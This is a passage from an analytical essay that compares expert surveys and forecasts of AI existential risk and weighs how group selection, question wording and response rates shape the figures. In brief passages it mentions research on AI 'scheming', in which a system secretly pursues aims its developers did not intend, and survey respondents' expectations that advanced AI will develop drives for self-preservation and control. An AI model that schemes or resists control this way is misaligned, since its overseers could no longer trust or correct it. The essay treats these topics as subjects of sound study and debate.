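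Price admits that *Challenger* is an easier case, because the engineers had designed the part that failed, and nobody has designed an AGI yet. He also considers the objection, which Grba raises too, that there are no objective probabilities for AI. Price answers that the engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that decision-makers must often work with experts' rough judgements.

Price's answer to another objection is weaker. The objection is that if tiny probabilities of huge disasters count, anyone could block any project by inventing a large enough disaster. Price replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny". But many of those figures come from the community whose neutrality is in dispute, so a critic who distrusts the community won't accept them. His advice to listen to experts "insofar as you can tell who they are" has the same problem. Price also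 discloses his own interest as a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Even so, his rule doesn't require anyone to trust safety specialists. A sceptic who considers them biased can still think a one in 1,000 chance plausible, which is easily enough to justify research but may not justify a drastic remedy. Grba describes a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considers making everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones so that the state could prevent a catastrophe. Adopting such a measure by mistake would also do great harm, so it needs a strong case of its own.

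### A sceptic who argues about the machines

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) questions the danger itself in his October essay, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* He disputes the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs better AI at an accelerating pace. He grants that some systems already improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes. But people chose its goals and tests, and Klainerman thinks it is nowhere near a process that could sustain itself.

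He compares the problem to the origin of life. After seventy years of work, chemists can make many of the components of a cell, but they can't get them to keep one another going. He also asks what a system would have to optimise to invent calculus, and says those who predict an explosion must explain how it would work.

Klainerman sets no test of who is qualified to judge AI risk, and he doesn't claim that mathematicians are qualified or that safety researchers aren't. His notes list company researchers' estimates without disputing their credentials. Marcus Williams of OpenAI, for example, reportedly put the chance of extinction within three years at 70%, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Klainerman objects when status replaces argument. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. Klainerman calls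 it irresponsible to make such a prediction with full confidence and the authority of a new medal. By that standard, a famous name adds little to a warning about AI or to a dismissal of one.

He is less careful when he relays Sankar's attack, which blames effective altruism for much of the alarm and compares its claims to authority with those of Lenin's vanguard. The argument about self-improvement does not depend on that passage.

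That argument covers only one route to catastrophe. An AI system could do terrible damage without redesigning itself, and Klainerman himself lists failures of control among the dangers that deserve immediate attention. His doubts also rest partly on a belief that the human mind reaches a reality beyond the physical world, which many scientists would reject. He puts the burden of proof on people who predict an explosion, whereas Price puts it on people who want to set the risk aside. Both can be right, since anyone who predicts an explosion should explain how it would happen, and anyone who wants to stop investigating the risk should have a very good reason.

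### Testing the community's claims

The critics have good evidence that many safety specialists read the same books, have the same funders and share friends, and that some avoid outside review. This is enough reason not to treat them as independent witnesses, but it is not evidence about whether people will be able to control advanced AI.

Criticism of the community is most useful when it leads to a closer look at particular experiments. In a paper described by Transformer, researchers compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend, with attempts to teach language to apes about fifty years ago. Scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into what the animals did. The researchers point out that a small, close-knit group wrote most of the papers on scheming, and that worried people may over-interpret ambiguous behaviour.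 They want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

Laboratories with no ties to that community could repeat the tests under stricter conditions. If the behaviour persisted, it would no longer matter much who had first reported it or what they believed about the distant future. The specialists would lose one of their reasons for concern if the behaviour disappeared.

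## Whether anyone's expertise reaches the probability of catastrophe

A laboratory test can show that an AI system schemes, but not how likely AI is to kill everyone. Estimating that probability also requires judging how capable later systems will be, whether people will notice trouble in time, and what governments will do about it. Safety specialists, published AI researchers and insiders have all offered estimates. If none of them knows enough to make one, the dispute over which group counts as expert is only about whose guesses to publish.

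### No past cases, no theory, no record

Narayanan and Kapoor defend roughly this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but object when governments restrict what people may do because of a probability that nobody can justify to those the restrictions harm, such as companies that want to release their models openly. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence, and they think forecasts about AI should be treated the same way.

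Most risk estimates rest on past cases. An insurer calculates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who make up the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only about 20%. The choice is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has pointed out that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, the main things forecasters are unsure about.

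Deaths that AI has already caused don't help much in estimating the probability of catastrophe either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few of them to establish a trend. Extrapolating from them anyway would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply to present systems, not the future ones that people fear.

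A good theory lets scientists estimate the probability of something that has never happened. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists can estimate the chance because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can infer how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address whether people could control such an AI.

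That leaves the forecaster's own record. Someone who has called many elections correctly has earned some trust about the next election, but not about aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor add a statistical argument that an ordinary record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even an event with a one in a million chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and never by more than a percentage point. Using a standard scoring rule, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the better forecaster had a 95% chance of the higher score.

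The number is that large partly because the two forecasters face different events, so luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a chance below 1%, it would take only about 1,000. A patient organiser could set such a test. The lack of similar cases is a harder problem, because the questions would have to be about things like dam failures and bank collapses, and a person who judged those well might still judge AI risk badly.

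Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules lead forecasters to give higher probabilities. The logarithmic rule, which the forecasting site Metaculus uses, imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, while overestimating a rare risk is barely penalized. So a forecaster who finds a wide range of answers plausible does best to choose one towards the top. There may be reasons for underestimating too, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave them aside because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others' freedom, whereas Price would put it on anyone who wants to ignore the danger.

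### Acting without a reliable number

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. They also advise against restricting AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. The objection seems right, because claiming that restrictions would raise the risk means comparing two probabilities of the kind they call guesses. They may have good qualitative reasons for their claim, but the people they criticise may also have good qualitative reasons for theirs.

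Governments often prepare for disasters without agreeing on how likely they are. RAND researchers make this point about the arrival of AGI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models mostly drafted under their direction. Military planners may disagree about the chance of a war over Taiwan, but they still plan how to respond. Governments could prepare for extinction from AI in the same way, up to a point. A contingency plan is cheap to write, but halting AI development would be very expensive, and whether it is worth the cost depends on roughly how large the risk is. A government that decides against a halt is also making a guess about the risk, namely that it is small enough to accept.

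The RAND researchers add that a bare probability often doesn't help an official choose, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't tell her whether a particular policy would change that chance. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers thought this problem was especially awkward for AI. The chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it has a clear meaning. It is much harder to say what "nobody tries" would mean for AI, because companies make their systems controllable as a normal part of making them useful.

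Officials can also misread a probability they have. Lina Khan, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, estimated the probability of AI doom at 15% and described herself as a techno-optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor say that her estimate is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist. They think experts are turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

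Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, wants policymakers to ask for more than a probability. He imagines a six-sided die on which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three sides, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But you have firm evidence for only one star in six, and up to four of the six sides could have one. The answers differ because you are dealing with both chance and ignorance. Lohn thinks ignorance dominates with AI, and that experts should therefore report how strong their evidence is for a catastrophe, how strong it is against one, and how much they don't know.

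Two people who both say 25% could then disagree. One might assign 25% for catastrophe, 75% against and nothing to ignorance. The other might assign 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% to ignorance, which also gives 25% if she counts only the evidence she has. A minister might want to act on the first answer but fund more research after hearing the second. The new figures would be as subjective as the old one, but experts could no longer present ignorance as a measurement.

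### Field's survey of 111 AI experts

Even if nobody can know the probability, specialists might still know more about it than other people. Their estimates are generally higher than those of AI authors, and the reason could be that they have learned something or that they were worried to begin with. Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind such disagreements in the survey that he reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

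Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of the people he invited had published at the NeurIPS conference, but he also invited about 100 doctoral students and about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey and where Field was a fellow. The averages he reports for the safety researchers all match sevenths (for example, 1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7), so he was probably averaging only seven people.

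Participants rated how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, and Field found that their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophic risk is generally overstated. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

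Few people fit either description perfectly. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views can be consistent, since a danger can deserve attention and still get too much of it in the press.

Field also asked how well people knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (He writes in his summary that only 21% had heard of it, but others knew a little about it.) The people who knew the safety terms least were the least concerned. Among those less familiar with scalable oversight, 41% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the term. Field suggests that scepticism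 may come more from not knowing the safety research than from disagreeing with it.

But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was weak, at −0.23, which means the two answers share about 5% of their variation. A few very worried people who know all the vocabulary could produce much of a correlation this small, and Field had recruited such people through the fellowship. Recalculating the correlation without them would show how much they contributed. The result also fits poorly with AI Impacts' finding that researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk estimate as everyone else.

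Field explains the correlation by learning. On this account, people come across the argument for instrumental convergence, find it convincing and start to worry. But if the correlation is real, it could also arise because worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. They would then know its terms even if reading had never changed anyone's mind. A computer scientist who thinks the idea is silly is unlikely to read the literature on scalable oversight.

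The vocabulary may also be responsible. "Instrumental convergence" names a claim, and most people who know the term probably met it in something written by a person who believes the claim. Field didn't test any terms that critics of AI risk use. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, rely on "construct validity", which means how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure, when they argue that exam results don't show whether an AI system can replace workers. If the survey had included that term, the people who knew it might have been less worried than average, and a sceptic could have concluded that fear of AI comes from not understanding measurement. People can also believe in instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Just over half of the sample expected drives for self-preservation to emerge in advanced AI, though most of them didn't know what specialists call the idea.

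Field ran an experiment that could help separate these explanations. Each participant read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. The survey software assigned the texts at random, so people who were already worried couldn't choose a warning. Afterwards, opinion had moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached that stage, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for the years of study that specialists say changed their minds.

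### The certainty trough

Specialists could also have the advantage of seeing a technology's faults at close range. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist who had studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, thought that the people who produce knowledge about a technology are often unsure of it, because they know which tests went badly and which assumptions they had to make. People one step away, who manage or use the technology without doing the research, are the most certain. Doubt rises again among people further away who distrust the institutions behind the technology. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research, the managers and users are in the trough. Collins and Evans noticed something similar about scientists who follow a dispute from an adjacent field.

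The pattern can support either side of the argument about AI. If it is applied to AI systems, the researchers who train and test them have good reason to trust them less than the executives who sell them do. But a risk estimate is also a product, so its makers should doubt it more than the officials and journalists who receive it do. Hinton expresses this kind of doubt when he offers 10% and adds that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

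Experts don't always pass on their doubts. *Wrong, but Useful* quotes a disease modeller who found it "quite a hard trick" to persuade a policymaker to rely on a model while explaining that the model isn't true. Another worried that officials would ignore important advice if modellers were too open about what they didn't know. AI safety specialists and sceptics who brief ministers face the same temptation to understate their uncertainty.

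Being close to a technology doesn't guarantee good judgement about it, either. For *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they dealt with, and concluded that modellers are sometimes worse than users at spotting the shortcomings of the models they build. She also found it hard to tell producers from users, partly because several sites contribute to the same model. The same is true at frontier AI companies. An employee who works on pretraining produces knowledge about one stage of a system and relies on what her colleagues tell her about the rest, so her doubts about pretraining carry more weight than her doubts about whether the finished system will obey people.

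### Experts against superforecasters

If specialists' worry came from knowledge, they should be able to pass some of it on to intelligent outsiders. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this most thoroughly, and published its latest results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In late 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that have been resolved) spent months trying to persuade each other about threats to humanity.

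The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but according to the institute's report on the tournament, "few minds were changed".

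This is some evidence against the idea that the experts had decisive knowledge that the superforecasters lacked, since months of conversation should have transferred at least part of it. But it isn't conclusive, because much of what experts know is hard to put into words, as Collins and Evans would point out, and because both groups may have been stubborn. The scoring may also have given participants little reason to change their forecasts. No one can wait until 2100 to settle a forecast, so the organisers rewarded people partly for predicting what other participants would say. Someone who expected the others to keep their forecasts would have had little to gain by changing their own.

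Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons participants gave and found mostly stories, such as an AI that accidentally wipes out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. They think nobody drew on special knowledge that would make one hunch more credible than another. If they had to choose, though, they would trust the superforecasters, because trained generalists have done better than subject experts in past forecasting research. They also suspect that even the superforecasters are too worried, since the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism and may attract people who already fear AI.

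After the tournament the institute brought together a group of people who were concerned about AI and a group who were sceptical. Lohn cites a study, almost certainly this one, in which the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 25% and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. Much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI, which people can't resolve by learning more about neural networks. RAND's researchers similarly observe that people with the same training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the risk.

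For its 2026 results, the institute surveyed a panel between 19 May and 10 June. It asked for the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Here the superforecasters were more worried than the experts, with a median of 70% compared with 62%. The general public's median was 35%. The forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

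So superforecasters don't dismiss every warning about AI. The two surveys had different participants and were more than three years apart, but they suggest that the groups disagree mainly about how an accident or attack could lead to human extinction. That is a huge step, from the 50 people who could die in one crash of a crowded airliner to the roughly eight billion who would die in an extinction.

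The panel also considered an intermediate disaster that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. In their written reasons, even participants whose views otherwise differed widely agreed that faster progress raises the danger because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one killed so many people. That is a political question, and years of work on interpretability don't obviously help answer it.

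### Records on AI progress

Some forecasts about AI can now be checked, and neither the experts nor the superforecasters did well. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. AI authors have also had to correct their forecasts. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, according to RAND's researchers.

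The experts' smaller error about the Olympiad is evidence of their knowledge of AI, but much weaker evidence that their estimates of extinction are better. Someone who generally expects too much of AI will look perceptive whenever it beats expectations, and the same tendency could lead her to exaggerate the chance of disaster. Predicting a medal requires judging only what a system can do, whereas predicting extinction also requires judging what it would try to do, who would stop it and whether anyone would survive, and no forecaster has a record on those further questions.

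Even so, forecasting records on shorter-term questions are worth keeping. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones if the milestones are meaningful. They mention a Metaculus question on which more than 1,300 forecasters had collectively given a 96% chance that machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams, they agreed with the forecast but thought it almost useless for policy.

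### Estimates before and after joining the field

To separate knowledge from selection, researchers would have to ask people for their risk estimates before and after they enter the field. Suppose a university polls all its new machine learning students. Those who later go into AI safety give a median of 20% at the start and 25% five years later, while their classmates stay at 5%. Fifteen points of the final 20-point gap existed before any of them had done safety research. If the future specialists had also started at 5%, their earlier worries couldn't explain the gap.

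The researchers would also have to keep polling the people who quit, whom surveys of current specialists miss.

A rise in estimates after joining could still come from one-sided reading or a wish to fit in. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that a high estimate has become a way to show commitment to the cause, and anonymous answers would reduce that pressure. A lottery for places would help more. If a fellowship like the one in Field's survey had more good applicants than places, it could fill some places at random. The applicants who missed out would then form a comparison group that had been just as worried at the outset. The organisers could also give half of the fellows, chosen at random, a reading list that gave critics as much space as believers. If estimates rose equally in both halves, one-sided reading would be an unlikely cause.

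Even if the rise did come from study, that wouldn't prove the new estimates correct. Students of phrenology presumably became surer of it as they learned more. So the same people should also forecast events that will soon be settled, such as whether an independent laboratory can reproduce a particular experiment on scheming. The institute's panel already answers some such questions. Its median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If specialists repeatedly beat AI authors and superforecasters on such questions, their forecasts about the early stages of a catastrophe would deserve more trust, though not yet their forecasts about whether it would end in extinction.

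## How far the group, the question and the response rate move the figure

Until someone polls specialists before and after they join the field, existing surveys can at least show how much a headline figure depends on whom the organisers ask, what they ask and who replies. All three usually differ between surveys, so it is hard to tell which one produced a surprising number. In a few surveys, different groups answered the same question, and these are the best place to start.

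### One questionnaire, four groups

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report the answers to a short questionnaire that they sent to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013. They chose four groups:

- people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (43 of 88 replied)
- people who had attended two Oxford conferences on AGI (72 of 111)
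- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers (26 of about 250)
- the 100 most cited living authors in AI (29 of 100)

Everyone had to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The mean probability given to that outcome was 24% among the AGI conference-goers, 18% among the philosophy conference-goers, 8% among the most cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers. The groups answered an identically worded question within months of each other, so the fourfold gap must come from who answered.

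The groups disagreed much less about when such machines would arrive. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among the AGI conference-goers, 2048 among the philosophy conference-goers and 2050 in the other two groups. The AGI conference-goers were much surer that superintelligence would follow within thirty years (a median of 90%, against 50–60% elsewhere), which may explain part of their worry. It can't explain the philosophy group's worry, because that group's 18% estimate of catastrophe was three times the Greek researchers', though their expectations about superintelligence were close. Müller and Bostrom describe the philosophy group as often critical of big claims about AI, so its high estimate didn't come from enthusiasts.

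Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so the people who attended knew who was asking. They also replied far more often than the others, which affected the overall mean of 18%. The AGI conference-goers were 20% of the people invited but supplied 42% of the answers, while the Greek researchers were 46% of the people invited and supplied 15%. If each group counts in proportion to the number invited, the mean falls by about a third:

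(88 × 18 + 111 × 24 + 250 × 6 + 100 × 8) / 549 ≈ 12%

This assumes that the people who did not reply would have answered like the members of their own group who did.

In their summary, Müller and Bostrom write that experts see about a one in three chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" result. If they had counted only the most cited authors and the Greek researchers, the figure would have been about one in five.

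Comparing a mean with a median could account for most of the apparent sharp fall in concern between Müller and Bostrom's survey and 2016. Müller and Bostrom's 18% is a mean, while *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5% among AI authors surveyed in 2016 about a nearly identical outcome. When AI authors answered a similar question in 2023, their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

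### An audience that chose to come

In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and presented counterarguments. They polled the audience before and after, and in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* they report the results for the 89 people, out of about 180 present, who answered both times. These respondents' mean risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% in about an hour. By comparison, the mean among AI authors rose by about two points between the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

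The audience's starting figure was three times the AI authors' mean, but the question differed as well as the group. Kestin and Soares adapted it from AI Impacts and told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They also offered seven bands instead of a blank to fill in, and five of the seven lay above 20%. They calculated the mean from the midpoint of each person's chosen band, so someone who thought the risk was one in a million counted as 2.5%.

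Kestin and Soares asked people at the event whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, word for word, and 93% did before the talk. When pollsters put the same sentence to 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70% agreed. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Opinion may have shifted between the polls, but a steady rise in concern can't be the whole explanation, because the undergraduates answered a year after the voters and agreed much less. A person who spends an evening at a talk with that title is probably worried already.

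Knowledge seems to have mattered less than the decision to attend. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave roughly the same estimates as people who had barely heard them. Afterwards, the 15 who had previously heard "a little" raised their estimates by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to establish how experts react, but the results show how quickly newcomers' estimates can change.

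### Asking for a worry instead of a probability

In the summer of 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers without asking for probabilities (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The team collected 43,325 papers in four AI-related categories on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. They found 165,226 authors, picked 99,516 at random and emailed them. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 50% more than AI Impacts had received in 2023. This group is broader than AI Impacts' because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

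O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk. The team concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and offers the figure as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative dangers.

The 3.4% for existential risk looks less striking beside the other categories. The researchers sorted the answers into about fifty, and even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%. Misinformation had 8.8% and jobs 7.1%. The researchers also counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, although permanent and severe disempowerment is part of a risk estimate. Adding those two categories would raise the 3.4% to at most 8.4%, which is still a small minority but more than double the published figure, and the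 increase would come only from regrouping the same answers. The researchers themselves combine several kinds of misuse and overuse to reach nearly 25%.

O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately avoided probabilities. They argue that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. They also object that the question leaves people no room to describe the danger in their own terms. This is their strongest point, and AI Impacts accepts that its respondents may not have been thinking much about literal extinction. The point about division is weaker, because the median, rather than the question, hides the researchers' disagreement.

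An open-ended question about researchers' greatest worry doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who answers "hype" may think extinction is impossible, or she may put it at 20% and expect hype to do more harm in the meantime.

AI Impacts criticised the UCL team's methods in October 2025, before the 2026 version of the paper appeared. It compared the team's 4% response rate with its own 15%, said that the choice of population wasn't transparent, and found no sign that the team had tried to reduce or measure non-response bias. In the 2026 paper, the team partly answers the complaint about transparency by listing the categories and dates. It also explains that it analysed only replies from people who finished the survey and consented, which probably accounts for the excluded replies that AI Impacts complained about. The complaint about bias still stands. The team sent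 two reminders but didn't pay participants, and although it concedes that respondents were probably unusual, it doesn't report comparing them with non-respondents.

The two surveys' response rates count different things. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. About 5.3% of the people invited finished it, and the 4,260 in the analysis make up 4.3%. AI Impacts' 15% counts everyone who entered any answer, and 14% reached the last page. The fairest comparison is between the people who finished, 14% against 5.3%. AI Impacts' response rate is still much higher on that measure, but the gap is smaller than a comparison of 15% with 4% suggests.

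### How one person can give both answers

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) points out that a high risk estimate is compatible with a worry about misinformation. A researcher who gives AI Impacts a risk estimate of 10% may well tell the UCL team that misinformation worries her most, because she already sees it every week.

AI Impacts' 2024 results suggest that such people are common. The 51% who gave a risk estimate of at least 10% and the 83% who were seriously concerned about false information add up to 134%, so at least 34% of respondents must belong to both groups. This assumes that the people who answered each question represent the respondents as a whole, which random assignment should roughly ensure. AI Impacts didn't ask these people for their single greatest worry, but many of them could have answered "misinformation" to the UCL team without contradicting their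 risk estimates.

A share of people is also easy to mistake for a probability. According to Playtech, ten of the 103 researchers (9.7%) in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 expected AI to have an extremely negative effect on humanity. That percentage isn't an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because a researcher among the 48.5% who expected a good effect could still have put that chance at 10%.

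### Small changes of wording

Wording also affects the answers in surveys that do ask for a probability. One version of AI Impacts' question asks about catastrophe caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". That is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so the answer should be no higher than for AI in general. Yet in both 2022 and 2023 the median was 10% for this version and 5% for the general one. AI Impacts assigns the versions at random, so the difference probably comes from the wording. Naming a cause may make the danger easier to imagine.

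In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that some questions require respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher expects. In the UCL survey, 24% disagreed that AGI was inevitable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do. Her overall estimate of catastrophe from such machines is 5%, but she would answer 10% after making the assumption. The objection applies to the questions about "extremely bad" outcomes and to Müller and Bostrom's question, but not to AI Impacts' general question, which is only about "future AI advances".

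The form of the answer has the largest effect. Karger and colleagues (2023), whom AI Impacts cites, gave one group examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction as "1 in X". The group's answers were nearly a million times lower than those from people who had answered in the usual way. A millionfold drop would turn the AI authors' 5% into 1 in 20 million.

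AI Impacts doubts that its own figures would fall this much. Someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would probably type 0 or 1 rather than 5. AI Impacts knows of only one study that found the effect, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate. If reflection removed the error, people who had thought a lot about the subject should have given much lower estimates than the rest, but theirs were similar or slightly higher. These are good reasons not to divide every risk estimate by a million, but weaker reasons to trust a 5% that a respondent typed in a few seconds.

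Survey organisers can offer words instead of numbers, but the answers are then hard to compare because a word like "substantial" could mean 5% or 50%. Müller and Bostrom recall that the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s. Of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk "negligible" and most of the others called it "substantial".

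### Catastrophes far smaller than extinction

The word "catastrophic" can cover much less than a risk estimate does. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming companies and governments took no new precautions, they gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons.

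That is more than four times the AI authors' median of 5% in 2023, and with a much shorter deadline. But a catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths (about one in 8,000 people alive), more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. An event could therefore qualify without killing anyone.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent and that some experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, such as financial loss. They also warn that small changes to the thresholds could move individual risks across the 10% line. Readers cannot add the 24 probabilities together, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

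The Delphi method also affects the agreement it reports, because experts see their colleagues' reasons before giving their final answers. They can correct misunderstandings this way, which is the point of the method. They can also drift towards the majority, so their final answers are less independent than their first ones.

### The estimates side by side

The last column of the table compares each result with AI Impacts' general question, which asks for a risk estimate with no deadline.

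| Source | Population and date | Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Four expert groups, 2012–2013 | Existential catastrophe, assuming human-level machines | 170 | Not given | 18% | No: assumption |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | AI authors, 2016 | "Extremely bad" effect of human-level machines | 352 | 5% | Not given | No: assumption, vaguer outcome |
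| Bensinger | Specialists, 2021 | Future drastically less valuable because AI defied its deployers' intentions | 44 | 30% | About 40% | No: broader outcome |
| AI Impacts | AI authors, 2022 | "Extremely bad" effect of advanced AI | 738 | 5% | Not given | No: vaguer outcome |
| AI Impacts | AI authors, 2023 | General question | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | Yes |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers, 2024 | Existential risk as greatest worry | 3,718 | None | None (3.4% of people) | No: not a probability |
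| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | AI authors, December 2024 | Three versions of the question combined | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | Nearly |
| Saeri and colleagues | Experts on AI, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or similar, within five years | 272 | Not given | 21.5% (highest of 24 risks) | No: much lower threshold |
| Summit on Existential Security | Specialists, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 59 | 25% | 34% | No: AI not mentioned |
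| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Harvard audience, March 2026 | General question, assuming little outside intervention | 89 | 40–60% band | 50.5% | No: assumption, answer bands |
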